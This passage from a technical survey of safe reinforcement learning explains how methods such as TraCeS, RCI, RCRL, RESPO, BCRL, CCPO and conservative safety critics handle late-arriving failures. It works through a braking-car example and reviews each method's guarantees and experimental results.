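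If the estimated probabilities are right, a policy that meets this limit also meets the original requirement, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). There is no such guarantee if the estimates are wrong. The limit may also be much stricter than the designer intended. If accepted runs have a cost of 0 and rejected runs have a cost of 7, the limit allows only 1.5% of runs to be rejected instead of 10%. Low and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gap between the two requirements, but they acknowledge that it becomes very loose for long runs.

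TraCeS was trained eight times on each of 12 tasks. The simulator labeled a run acceptable if its total cost was at most 25, but the agent saw neither the cost nor the limit. The trained policies' average cost was below 25 on every task, while PPO-Lagrangian's exceeded 25 on five, even though it received the true cost and limit. TraCeS often earned less reward, for example 2,885 instead of 3,313 with the four-legged Ant. The constraint requires 90% of runs to be acceptable, and an average just under the limit, such as 24.7 on one task, doesn't show that this was met.

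In the main experiments, the simulator labelled partial runs as well as whole ones, every 20 steps in the longer tasks and every 5 in the shorter ones, and the estimator had already learned from an existing dataset. With only one label at the end of each of 5,000 runs, the average cost met the limit on two of four tasks, slightly exceeded it on a third and was twice the limit on HalfCheetah. In a small test, people labelled whether a simulated HalfCheetah stayed upright for 150 steps. TraCeS succeeded in 67% of evaluation runs, compared with 50% for an earlier method called RLSF, but each figure comes from only 30 runs.

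Low and colleagues state that the learned costs do not recover the hidden ones. The estimator assigns cost to steps that are more common in rejected runs than in accepted ones, so it can miss a harmful step that is common in both. In their plots, the learned cost usually peaks near the moment the hidden total passes 25.

Frequent labels help the estimator find a violation, but when the failure comes late, they draw the cost away from the decision that caused it. A partial run counts as acceptable if no violation has occurred yet, even when one has become inevitable. If a monitor labels the braking car every 5 steps, it accepts each partial run until just before the collision. The estimator then has to assign almost the entire cost to the last five steps, long after it was too late for the car to stop. A single label at the end allows the estimator to assign the cost to an earlier step, though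 the results above suggest that this is harder to learn.

### Moving the cost of a stop signal to earlier steps

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses a different signal, in which a supervisor watches each run and stops it at the first unsafe transition. The agent learns offline from a fixed set of these runs, so it cannot try anything out or ask for more labels, whereas TraCeS requests new labels as the policy changes.

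Their method, RCI, gives a stopped run a total cost C of 1 and any other run a total cost of 0. It trains a recurrent network to predict this total and then reads off the network's prediction Ĉ_t after each step of the run. The cost of step t is the change in the prediction,

$$\tilde c_t = \hat C_t - \hat C_{t-1},$$

with Ĉ before the first step set to zero. The last step also receives whatever is needed to make the costs add up to C.

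Suppose a network trained on many runs of the braking car predicts a crash with probability 0.1 at the start. The prediction stays at 0.1 until the car passes 40 m at 20 m/s without braking, then rises to 1. The first step gets a cost of 0.1, the step past 40 m gets 0.9, and the collision gets 0. Most of the cost now falls on the step where the crash becomes certain, so temporal-difference updates no longer have to carry it back through 25 states.

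This redistribution is guaranteed not to change which policies are allowed or which of them is best. The costs of each run still add up to C, so every policy has the same expected cost as before, and the Lagrangian is the same for every multiplier. This holds however bad the network's predictions are, because the correction at the last step makes up for any error. The guarantee therefore does not ensure that the cost is assigned to the right step. For example, a network that always predicts zero also satisfies it, but leaves the whole cost at the last step.

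The proof uses undiscounted totals, although the paper defines the cost limit with discounting. With γ = 0.99, moving a cost 25 steps earlier, from the collision to the decision, makes it count for about 29% more. Strictly speaking, this changes the problem, but the change is useful for late failures because it offsets some of the discounting that reduces their weight.

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on a simulated highway and on a robot arm that has to reach a target without entering a spherical danger zone. They collected 5,000 runs per environment, using policies trained without regard to safety, and compared RCI with the raw stop signal and with a classifier that predicts dangerous steps. All three used the same offline algorithm, which keeps the policy close to the actions in the data and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. They report roughly five times fewer violations with RCI in both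 environments. On the highway, the cost learned with RCI rose gradually as the car approached traffic, whereas the cost learned from the raw signal stayed near zero until just before a violation.

RCI was also more robust than the alternatives when the stop signal was up to 15 steps early or late, and when a fifth of the runs had the wrong label. The reported difference in return between RCI and an agent that ignored safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), but with so few training runs the test could easily miss a moderate loss in return.

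The method finds steps after which violations are more likely in the data, but those steps don't necessarily cause the violations. When the lorry turns off and reveals the wall 45 m ahead, a network trained on cars that brake gently will immediately predict a higher chance of a violation, because those cars nearly always crash. The method then assigns most of the cost to the moment the wall appears, when the driver has done nothing wrong, and little to the weak braking that follows. RCI has in effect learned the boundary of the recorded policies' feasible set, but the largest feasible set may extend further. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the costs reflect statistical associations and identify risky situations rather than hazardous actions. Their method also handles only a single yes-or-no constraint.

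Both environments produced many violations because the recorded policies drove aggressively and ignored the danger zone. The experiments therefore test whether RCI can handle failures that come without an explanation, but not whether it can handle a shortage of failures. A dataset recorded by careful drivers would contain few stop signals, and redistributing their cost would not add more.

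## Value functions that record the worst future violation

A cost of 1 per crash gives an agent the same signal for stopping half a metre from a wall as for stopping fifty metres away. If the designer can also measure how close each state is to a violation, the agent can learn from runs without violations. Its value function can then record the worst moment of the future trajectory, without discounting it for coming late. Control engineers compute such values using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and several research groups have built them into reinforcement learning.

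### The worst moment instead of the sum

The designer supplies a constraint function h(s) that is positive if state s violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. For the braking car, h can be minus the gap to the wall, so it is −30 at a distance of 30 m. The reachability value of a state is the largest value that h will take from then on, either under a given policy π or under the best possible policy:

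$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi V_h^\pi(s).$$

A policy never violates the constraint starting from state s if its reachability value at s is at most zero. A state is recoverable if the lowest value any policy can achieve from it is at most zero.

To see how this works for the car, let the calculation run past the wall, as if the car could drive through it. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m to stop. If it brakes fully from 30 m, it comes to rest 10 m beyond the wall, so the best achievable value is +10. From 50 m it stops 10 m short, and the value is −10. In general, the best value at distance d and speed v is v²/10 − d. The policy that brakes at only 3 m/s² needs 67 m to stop, so its own values are higher:

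| Distance at 20 m/s | h now | Best achievable value | Value for the gentle braker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | −70 | −30 | −3 |
| 50 m | −50 | −10 | +17 |
| 45 m | −45 | −5 | +22 |
| 30 m | −30 | +10 | +37 |

The sign of the best value separates unrecoverable from recoverable states long before a collision. At 30 m the wall is 20 steps away and every cost so far is zero, but the best value is already positive. At 45 m and 50 m the best value and the gentle braker's value differ in sign, because these states are in the largest feasible set but not in the gentle braker's feasible set.

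The worst moment of a trajectory comes either now or later, which gives a Bellman equation for each value:

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max\{h(s),\, V_h^\pi(s')\}, \qquad V_h^*(s) = \max\{h(s),\, \min_a V_h^*(s')\},$$

where s′ is the next state. In continuous time, the second equation becomes a partial differential equation,

$$\max\{\,h(s) - V(s),\ \min_a \nabla V(s)\cdot f(s,a)\,\} = 0,$$

where f(s,a) is the rate at which the state changes under action a. For a car that brakes at b m/s², V changes at the rate v(1 − b/5). Full braking keeps it constant, while braking at 3 m/s² lets it rise by 0.4v per second. For the gentle braker 45 m from the wall, V therefore starts at −5 and passes zero after about 0.7 s, when the car becomes unrecoverable.

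Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis solves this equation on a grid, so it works only when the dynamics are known and there are few state variables. Reinforcement learning can estimate the same values from experience, but only with a version of the Bellman equation that corrects wrong estimates.

### What the discount does to the answer

The undiscounted equation has many wrong solutions. Suppose the car has parked 10 m from the wall, and a network wrongly estimates its value as +5. The next state is the same as the current one, so the update computes max{−10, 5} and leaves the estimate at 5 forever. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a discounted form that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019:

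$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max\{h(s),\, V(s')\}.$$

With γ = 0.99, each update now removes 1% of the error, and the estimate for the parked car falls toward −10. The equation has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it.

However, that solution differs from the worst future violation. The first term mixes in the current h, which is never higher than the worst h still to come, so discounting can only lower the value. For a car that keeps approaching the wall, the discounted value works out as a weighted average,

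$$(1-\gamma)\left[h(s_0) + \gamma h(s_1) + \gamma^2 h(s_2) + \dots\right],$$

in which the early, harmless steps weigh most. As a result, the boundary moves closer to the wall. The last column below shows how fast the car hits the wall if it holds 20 m/s until the discounted value of full braking reaches zero, then brakes fully:

| Discount factor | Distance where the value reaches zero | Impact speed |
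|---|---|---|
| no discount | 40 m | no impact |
| 0.999 | 39.5 m | 2.3 m/s |
| 0.99 | 35.0 m | 7.1 m/s |
| 0.9 | 13.8 m | 16.2 m/s |

The discount that makes the value learnable therefore brings back some of the myopia. A fixed safety margin only partly corrects this, because the error varies with speed. With γ = 0.99, the boundary is off by 5 m at 20 m/s but by only 0.7 m at 10 m/s, so a margin wide enough for fast cars is too cautious for slow ones. The designer can also move γ closer to 1, but the estimates then take longer to lose their initial errors.

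### One constraint for every starting state

Earlier work that combined reachability with reinforcement learning mostly trained the safest possible policy, which always takes the action with the lowest reachability value. The braking car would stand still. Yu and colleagues point out that the agent only has to take the safest action at the boundary of the feasible set and can pursue reward inside it. Their method, reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), trains one policy to do both. It solves

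$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[V_r^\pi(s)\,\mathbf 1_{s\in S_f} - V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbf 1_{s\notin S_f}\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_h^\pi(s) \le 0 \ \text{ for every starting state } s \in S_f,$$

where S_f is the largest feasible set and the indicator **1** equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. From recoverable starting states, the policy maximises reward without ever violating the constraint. From the others it keeps the worst violation as small as possible.

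A CMDP has one limit on average cost, whereas RCRL has a separate constraint for each starting state. A policy that crashes whenever the lorry reveals the wall therefore breaks a constraint, however rare that situation is. Yu and colleagues prove that if the starting states include every state in the largest feasible set, any policy that satisfies the constraints has that set as its own feasible set. Such a policy has neither fault, since it never enters an unrecoverable state and always escapes when escape is possible.

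The algorithm does not know S_f in advance. It therefore gives every state its own Lagrange multiplier λ(s), which a neural network computes, and trains the policy to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[-V_r^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)\,V_h^\pi(s)\right]$$

while the multiplier network tries to maximise it. In a recoverable state, λ(s) rises until the policy satisfies the constraint there. In an unrecoverable state no policy can satisfy it, so λ(s) climbs to a preset maximum. At that point the safety term outweighs the reward, and the policy concentrates on limiting the damage. The multiplier ends up marking the unrecoverable states, although nobody labelled them.

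Rare states are still hard to learn. The multiplier network learns about the revealed wall only when that situation appears in the data, and it may confuse it with ordinary braking, where a small multiplier is enough.

Yu and colleagues also prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and requires the value estimates to update fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. They acknowledge that their experiments only approximate these conditions. The proof also treats the solution of the discounted equation as the true reachability value. The two differ when γ is below 1, as they do for the car, so the theorem does not establish that the final policy is safe from every recoverable state.

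### How well RCRL worked

Yu and colleagues first used a double integrator to test whether the method finds the right boundary. This system is an object whose position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5, while the controller can change the velocity by at most 0.5 per unit of time. It is like the braking car, but with a wall on each side. An object moving right at position 1 can stop in time only if its speed is at most 2. The feasible set of the trained policy closely matched the exact set from a numerical Hamilton-Jacobi solver.

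In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle of radius 1 m while staying between 0.5 m and 1.5 m above the ground. The circle reaches from 0 m to 2 m, so a safe quadrotor has to leave it at the top and bottom. The test compared a version of RCRL with four methods built on the same base algorithm, SAC, over five training runs each. RCRL learned a policy that stayed within the limits and followed the circle closely wherever they allowed. A fixed-penalty method and an ordinary Lagrangian method tracked the circle more closely but broke the limits.

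The other two baselines used safety conditions that the designer specifies in advance. The first, a control barrier function, limits how fast h may rise as the system gets closer to a violation. It produced no violations, but the quadrotor only moved horizontally. The second, a safety index, combines distance and speed in a hand-chosen formula, and its quadrotor flew above the upper limit. The braking car shows that such conditions can be too strict or too lax. With the settings from these experiments, in metres and seconds, the barrier function would require 200 m of clear road at 20 m/s, five times the true stopping distance. The safety index would indicate no danger until the car was 4.5 m from the wall. RCRL learns the boundary from data, so the designer does not have to guess these settings.

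During training, the quadrotor started at many heights and vertical speeds, including states outside the limits. In evaluation, it always started at rest from one of four positions where hovering was safe. The reported violation rates therefore show that the policy avoids violations from these safe starts, but they do not measure how often it escapes from dangerous states that are still recoverable.

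Finally, Yu and colleagues trained simulated robots in Safety Gym to reach a goal without touching obstacles. The robots sensed their surroundings through simulated lidar, and the algorithm estimated h from the nearest obstacle. RCRL had the lowest violation rate of the methods compared, and its return was similar or better. The other methods included PPO-Lagrangian and versions of PPO with the two hand-written conditions. These results were strong for 2022, though the paper presents them mainly as training curves. In these tasks the algorithm used the largest h observed in the rest of each run, which avoids the discount but misses any violation that would come after the episode ends.

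Violations were more common early in training because RCRL explores the boundary of the feasible set. Yu and colleagues aim for safety after training and leave safety during training to later work.

### When the agent is already violating the constraint

In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) argue that RCRL does not ensure that an agent outside the feasible set will return to it, that its training signal is weak, and that it only works when the dynamics and the policy are deterministic.

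A drone hovering at 1.8 m, above its 1.5 m ceiling, illustrates the objection about returning. Its h is 0.3, and its reachability value is also 0.3 whether it stays there forever or descends at once, because the worst violation is the present one. RCRL therefore does not favor descending. A sum of costs would distinguish the two choices, because every further step above the ceiling adds to it. Every return from outside the feasible set involves at least one violation, because a state from which the agent could return without one would already be recoverable. So the objection applies only if the agent survives that violation, which rules out a crash that destroys the car.

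The weak signal has the same cause. If a policy improves but its worst moment stays the same, the reachability value at every earlier state stays the same too. An agent can even keep committing violations slightly smaller than the worst one without worsening that value. This matters more for speed limits than for fatal collisions, which can happen only once.

The objection about randomness is the most serious of the three. Suppose a car on ice stops 10 m short of the wall in 99% of runs and ends up 10 m beyond it in the other 1%. The large margin in most runs outweighs the collisions in the others, so the average reachability value is −9.8, which suggests that the car is safe.

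The answer of Ganai and colleagues is an algorithm called RESPO, which replaces the worst violation with the probability of ever violating the constraint. They call it the reachability estimation function, and it satisfies

$$\phi^\pi(s) = \max\{\mathbf 1_{s\ \text{violates}},\ \mathbb{E}\left[\phi^\pi(s')\right]\}.$$

For the car on ice, φ is 0.01. A network p(s) estimates this probability for the safest policy, and the algorithm uses it to decide how much reward should count in each state. The policy minimises

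$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\left(-V_r^\pi(s) + \lambda V_c^\pi(s)\right)(1-p(s)) + V_c^\pi(s)\,p(s)\right],$$

where V_c is the usual discounted sum of costs and λ is a single number. If p is 0, this is an ordinary Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero. If p is 1, the reward disappears and the agent only reduces cost. In between, one unit of cost weighs as much as λ + p/(1 − p) units of reward. With λ = 10, the weight is 11 at p = 0.5 and 109 at p = 0.99.

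The estimate p also helps when the cost limit is zero and unavoidable violations keep raising the multiplier λ. RESPO multiplies each increase by 1 − p, so unrecoverable states, where p is close to 1, barely affect λ. The policy can then avoid violations where that is possible and still perform the task elsewhere.

Ganai and colleagues discount p by γ at every step to train it, which makes later failures look less certain. With γ = 0.99, an inevitable failure 100 steps away gives p a value of 0.37. RESPO would then treat the state as mostly recoverable, and the reward would keep 63% of its weight. The sum V_c also discounts this failure.

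They also prove that the optimal policy returns to the feasible set whenever some policy can, provided the dynamics are deterministic and γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the alternative policies. Suppose that returning takes 50 steps, each with a cost of 1, while another policy stays outside indefinitely but violates the constraint only every tenth step. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted cost is 39.5 for returning and 9.5 for staying outside, so the agent never returns. With γ = 0.999, the totals are about 49 and 99, so returning is better. The experiments used γ = 0.99, so the theorem does not ensure a return in every situation of this kind.

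### What RESPO achieved

The main comparison covered six simulated tasks with five training runs per method. The seven safe baselines included RCRL, PPO-Lagrangian and a control barrier function. RESPO gave the best balance of reward and safety overall. In PointButton, where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had more than three times as many violations. In HalfCheetah, RESPO had no violations and the highest return of the safe methods. In DroneCircle, where random noise disturbed every movement, PPO-Lagrangian earned the most reward but had far more violations than RESPO, which had almost none.

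In a further experiment, Ganai and colleagues kept p but restored the reachability value in place of the summed cost, and violations were very high. In another, they used PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero, which gave few violations but a reward close to zero. The method was also sensitive to the learning rate of p. Making it ten times faster or slower roughly halved the reward, and changing it by a factor of a hundred almost eliminated the reward. If p learns too fast, it tracks the current policy's mistakes instead of the safest policy. If it learns too slowly, the multiplier becomes very large before p is accurate.

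In a small test on the double integrator outside the feasible set, RESPO brought the object back and RCRL did not. However, the test used a cost of 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise, which removed the graded measure that RCRL depends on. Nearly all unrecoverable states then had a value of about 1, so RCRL's values did not distinguish mild violations from severe ones. The drone example shows that the objection is right in principle, but the difference between the methods might be smaller with a well-chosen h than it was in this test.

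RESPO can also rank constraints. In one test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time. The constraints, from most to least important, were avoiding the walls, keeping the drones at least 0.5 m apart, and keeping them within 0.8 m of each other. The algorithm learned a separate violation probability for each of the first two, which were hard constraints, and pursued lower-ranked goals only as far as the higher-ranked constraints allowed. Its drones never touched the walls, though they briefly came too close to each other. The drones trained with PPO-Lagrangian, RCRL and Feasible Actor-Critic all hit a wall, but those methods had no way to rank the constraints in this test.

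### Learning the safe set from recorded data

Reachability values suit offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed dataset. The feasible set depends on the dynamics and the constraint, so an algorithm can estimate it before considering reward. FISOR (Zheng et al., 2024) takes this approach. According to *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026), FISOR learns the best achievable reachability value from data and treats the states where that value is at most zero as the safe set. The algorithm therefore does not have to balance a policy against a multiplier that keeps changing.

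The Bellman equation for the best value contains a minimum over actions, which is risky offline. A network may wrongly predict a low value for an action missing from the dataset, and no data will correct the mistake. Brahmanage and Kumar address this problem with expectile regression, which estimates a value close to the minimum from recorded actions alone by penalising overestimates more heavily than underestimates. Suppose the data contain two equally common actions in a state, with future costs of 0 and 10. Ordinary regression gives an estimate of 5. If overestimates count nine times as much as underestimates, the estimate is 1, much closer to the better action's cost of 0.

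FISOR handles only constraints that the agent must never violate. Brahmanage and Kumar extend the approach to a limit on total cost, which suits quantities such as fuel or wear. They give the agent a budget δ that changes as it acts. Let Q_c^*(s,a) be the lowest expected total cost that any policy can achieve from state s if the agent first takes action a. The action is admissible if Q_c^*(s,a) ≤ δ, meaning that at least one policy can keep the expected total cost within the budget. The agent maximises reward among the admissible actions.

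If the dynamics are deterministic, the algorithm can simply subtract each cost from the budget. With random dynamics this can leave the agent without any admissible action. Suppose an action costs nothing now but leads with equal probability to a state that needs no further cost or to one that needs at least 10. The expected cost is 5, so a budget of 6 permits the action. In the bad case, the agent then has a budget of 6 and needs 10. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget by

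$$\delta' = V_c^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

If we ignore discounting, the new budget is 1 in the good case and 11 in the bad one. In both cases it covers the lowest-cost policy available plus the earlier surplus of 1, and the average budget is still 6. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy that takes only admissible actions meets the original limit on expected cost. Such a policy may earn less reward than the best policy under that limit, because the rule also excludes some policies that meet the limit.

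The budget also brings back a weakness of expected cost limits. An agent that has had bad luck receives a larger budget, which is offset by runs with low costs. This is reasonable when the cost is fuel but not when it is collisions. A budget of zero restores a hard constraint, since it admits only actions that allow the agent to avoid all future cost. However, a learned estimate is rarely exactly zero, so a designer would need to tolerate small positive values and would again risk admitting actions that lead to late failures, whose estimated cost is small because of discounting.

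The proof assumes exact values, while the practical algorithm, BCRL, uses learned ones. BCRL combines each recorded transition with random budgets large enough to permit that transition, then trains an ordinary offline algorithm on the result. When the agent runs, BCRL relies on the policy staying close to the admissible examples in its training data and does not check actions against the budget.

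Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on 38 tasks from the DSRL benchmark against four methods that can also adapt to different cost limits. Each result covers three training runs, three limits and 20 evaluation episodes. The table shows average normalised reward, then average cost as a multiple of the limit:

| Method | Safety Gym, 21 tasks | Bullet Gym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
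| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

In each group, BCRL earned the highest reward of the methods whose average cost stayed within the limit. Its lead over CAPS was very small in the first two groups and large in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Costs also varied widely between runs. In one button-pressing task, BCRL's average cost was 0.79 times the limit with a spread of ±2.10, so some results must have been well over the limit.

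The researchers also trained the methods on recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. BCRL's ships deviated from the human-steered route by 52 m on average, compared with 87 m for CAPS's ships, and succeeded in 88% of cases, compared with 73%. Their rate of close-quarters encounters with other vessels was 0.26, slightly higher than the 0.23 for CAPS's ships but lower than the 0.30 for the human crews. In this task, the method mainly reproduced competent human behaviour. Crews rarely have to escape an imminent collision, so such data probably contain few examples of recovery.

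### Updates that improve reward and safety together

Even with an accurate safety value, training can go wrong if the reward and safety updates push the policy in opposite directions. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) addresses this with a new safety value and a new update rule.

Their value starts from an unsafety score u(s) between 0 and 1, which is 0 in every state that satisfies the constraints and grows with the size of a violation. It then follows

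$$F^\pi(s) = u(s) + \gamma\,(1-u(s))\,\mathbb{E}\left[F^\pi(s')\right].$$

If u is always 0 or 1, this value function is the constraint decay function of the previous section, which equals γ^N when a violation is N steps away. A graded score also distinguishes mild from severe violations. With γ = 0.97, a violation 20 steps away contributes 0.54 if its score is 1 and 0.27 if its score is 0.5.

For a deterministic system and policy, F is zero in the policy's feasible set and positive everywhere else. The discount therefore cannot move the boundary, whereas it does when h is negative in safe states. Because all safe states have a score of 0, F does not record how close a safe run came to a violation. In practice, Hao and colleagues use a smooth approximation that leaves F slightly above zero in feasible states, so they have to draw the boundary at a small positive value. F can fall below that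 value when a failure is far enough in the future.

The cone-constrained policy optimisation (CCPO) update rule compares the direction of change in the policy's parameters that increases reward fastest with the one that reduces risk fastest. If they conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other. It then rescales the corrected directions so that neither dominates, and adds them. All weighted sums of the corrected directions form a cone, which gives the method its name.

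Suppose the policy has two parameters, the reward gradient is (10, 0), and the risk-reducing direction is (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (9.4, 0.8), which would increase risk because the reward gradient is much larger. The correction changes the two directions to (6.4, 4.8) and (0, 0.8). Scaled to length 1 and added, they give (0.8, 1.6), which increases reward and reduces risk. If the original directions were exact opposites, both corrected directions would be zero, and the update would stop because no small change could improve both reward and risk.

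Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step size, every update made under conflict increases the return and reduces the risk. They also prove that the policy reaches a prescribed risk level within a bounded number of updates and then stays there. Lagrangian methods usually guarantee only that training converges eventually, and their multipliers can let the cost rise again during training.

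The "finite steps" in the title are training updates, so the guarantee does not limit how many steps a car needs to recover. The guarantee also applies to a single risk figure for the whole policy, which can fall while the risk in some rare state rises. Real training uses gradients estimated from samples, and these estimates are least reliable when violations are rare.

The main experiment was an emergency-braking problem with a computable optimal solution. CCPO stayed feasible from every state tested, and its performance was on average 1.05% below the optimum. The constrained baselines either had larger gaps or violated the constraint. The learned boundary followed the true one over most of the state space. The policy also had low violation rates on four nonlinear control tasks. Braking is a good test for myopia because the true boundary is known, but it has few state variables, and the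 method has not yet been shown to be as accurate on larger problems.

### A good measure and an accurate boundary

To use the reachability value, the designer has to choose a constraint function that measures how close a state is to violation. Distance to the nearest obstacle is an obvious choice for a car. It is harder to measure how close a robot is to dropping a glass or a chemical plant is to exploding. With several constraints, the designer usually takes the largest of their functions, so the units matter. If one function is in metres and another in degrees, an agent that can no longer satisfy both constraints may collide with something to avoid slight overheating.

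The measure must also be positive during a violation. A real car stops at the wall, so the negative of the gap never rises above zero, and a crash gets the same value as a perfect stop. The +10 at 30 m appears only because the calculation continues past the wall. In Safety Gym, the measure can be positive inside hazard zones because the robot can drive through them. For a solid obstacle, the designer could add the impact speed to h so that a harder collision has a higher value.

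A suitable measure of violation partly relieves the safety paradox, in which safer policies produce fewer violations to learn from. A car that stops 2 m from the wall gives a value of −2, which shows how much room it had left. Delay remains a problem because one-step updates carry this information back only one state at a time.

Errors matter most near the boundary, where the value is close to zero. If the estimate is 5 m too low when the car is 200 m from the wall, the best value is estimated as −165 instead of −160, and the car behaves the same. At 40 m, the same error lets the car hold 20 m/s for another 5 m, and it then hits the wall at 7 m/s even under full braking. An error of 1 m leads to a collision at about 3 m/s. Ordinary training minimises the average squared error over all visited states, so it gives no special weight to the few states where a small error can change the value's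 sign.

Maximising reward makes errors in the learned value function more dangerous, because the best policy often runs along the boundary. If the network underestimates the danger in some places, the agent has an incentive to go there. A designer can require the value to stay below −5 instead of 0, which gives the car 5 m to spare but reduces reward somewhat in every run. The margin needed depends on how large the errors are, which the designer can check only where the true boundary is known or where the agent can safely test it. When a supervisor reports only whether a crash occurred, there is no graded h, so the agent has to estimate the probability of failure instead.

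## Estimating the probability of failure and detecting dead ends

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the discounted probability of future failure. Unlike the reachability value, it needs only a signal indicating whether a failure has occurred, and the agent can use it to reject risky actions before taking them. But discounting shrinks the estimate when failure comes late, so the critic may not distinguish safe states from unrecoverable ones, known as dead ends in much of this literature.

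### A critic trained on failures alone

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic for robots whose failures are easy to recognise but hard to describe in advance, such as falling over or dropping an object. Let I(s) be 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. The critic for a policy π satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right],$$

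where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π takes there. A certain failure N steps away gives a value of γ^N. This is the constraint decay function again, except that the first action is left open, so the agent can compare actions before it commits to one.

The agent then sets a threshold ε and blocks every action above it:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s) \propto \begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a)\le\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

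Suppose the braking car is 41 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and its policy holds speed with probability 0.5, brakes gently with probability 0.3 and brakes fully with probability 0.2. If the car holds its speed for one step, it is 39 m from the wall and can no longer stop. Even if it then brakes fully, it crashes 35 steps after the choice, so with γ = 0.95 the critic's value for holding speed is 0.17. The car can still stop after one step of gentle braking, so both kinds of braking have a value of 0 if it brakes fully afterwards. A threshold of 0.1 therefore blocks holding speed, and the probabilities of gentle and full braking rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

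A critic needs examples of failure in its training data before it can predict failures. Srinivasan and colleagues first train it where failures are tolerable, for example in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot, and then use it to restrict the agent while it learns a new task. They tested this on simulated navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects with a five-fingered hand. They report substantially fewer failures than with earlier methods, and faster learning. The critic can only help with dangers that the old and new tasks share.

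### Why a critic might overestimate risk on purpose

A critic's estimates are least reliable for actions the agent has rarely tried. If the network underestimates the risk of such an action, the threshold lets it through, and the agent discovers the mistake by failing. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to err on the side of caution. They add a term to its usual squared error:

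$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim \text{data}}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right).$$

Training minimises this term, so it lowers the estimates for actions that are common in the stored data and raises them for actions the current policy prefers. If the critic could store a separate value for each action, the estimate would settle at

$$Q(s,a) = \text{usual target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

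where β is the action's share of the data in that state. Suppose the car braked in 90% of the stored cases and held its speed in 10%, and the current policy now does each half the time. With α = 0.1, the estimated risk of holding speed rises by 0.4, while that of braking falls by 0.04. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's choices, but it can slightly underestimate the risk of a familiar action.

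At each step, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk among those that pass the threshold. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate anyway. The threshold is

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\left(\chi - \hat V\right),$$

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and V̂ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. A network's errors are usually much larger than that, so in practice the rule probably often comes down to picking the candidate that looks safest.

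The method also limits estimated risk when it updates the policy, much as Constrained Policy Optimization limits cost. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the new policy's failure probability that holds with high probability. Their bound adds a sampling error to the earlier bound of Achiam and colleagues and subtracts Δ/(1−γ), where Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the earlier bound exceeded the limit by about 1,400ε_c, so Δ would have to be 14 times ε_c to cancel the excess. The new bound shows why overestimation helps, but it guarantees little unless the overestimation is large.

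In the experiments, simulated agents had to cross a maze with traps, push a block without toppling it or moving it out of bounds, and walk on four legs without falling. The conservative critic reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. Two of the other methods also reached almost zero failures, but much later in training. Each result averages four training runs. Even with χ = 0, the agents failed quite a few times because the critic was inaccurate at first. Average failures fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes.

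### Late failures look almost safe

Overestimation protects against unfamiliar actions, but it does not undo the discount. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), makes it possible to calculate how much a critic can still see. Suppose the environment is deterministic and every dead end leads to failure within H steps. If V* is the lowest risk value that any policy can achieve, then

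$$V^*(s) = 0 \ \text{ in safe states}, \qquad V^*(s) \ge \gamma^{H-1} \ \text{ in dead ends}.$$

An action that leads into a dead end is one step further from failure, so its value is at least γ^H. A threshold of γ^H therefore blocks every such action, and an agent that starts in a safe state never enters a dead end. The proof needs an exact critic. A learned critic has to be accurate enough to distinguish γ^(H−1) from zero:

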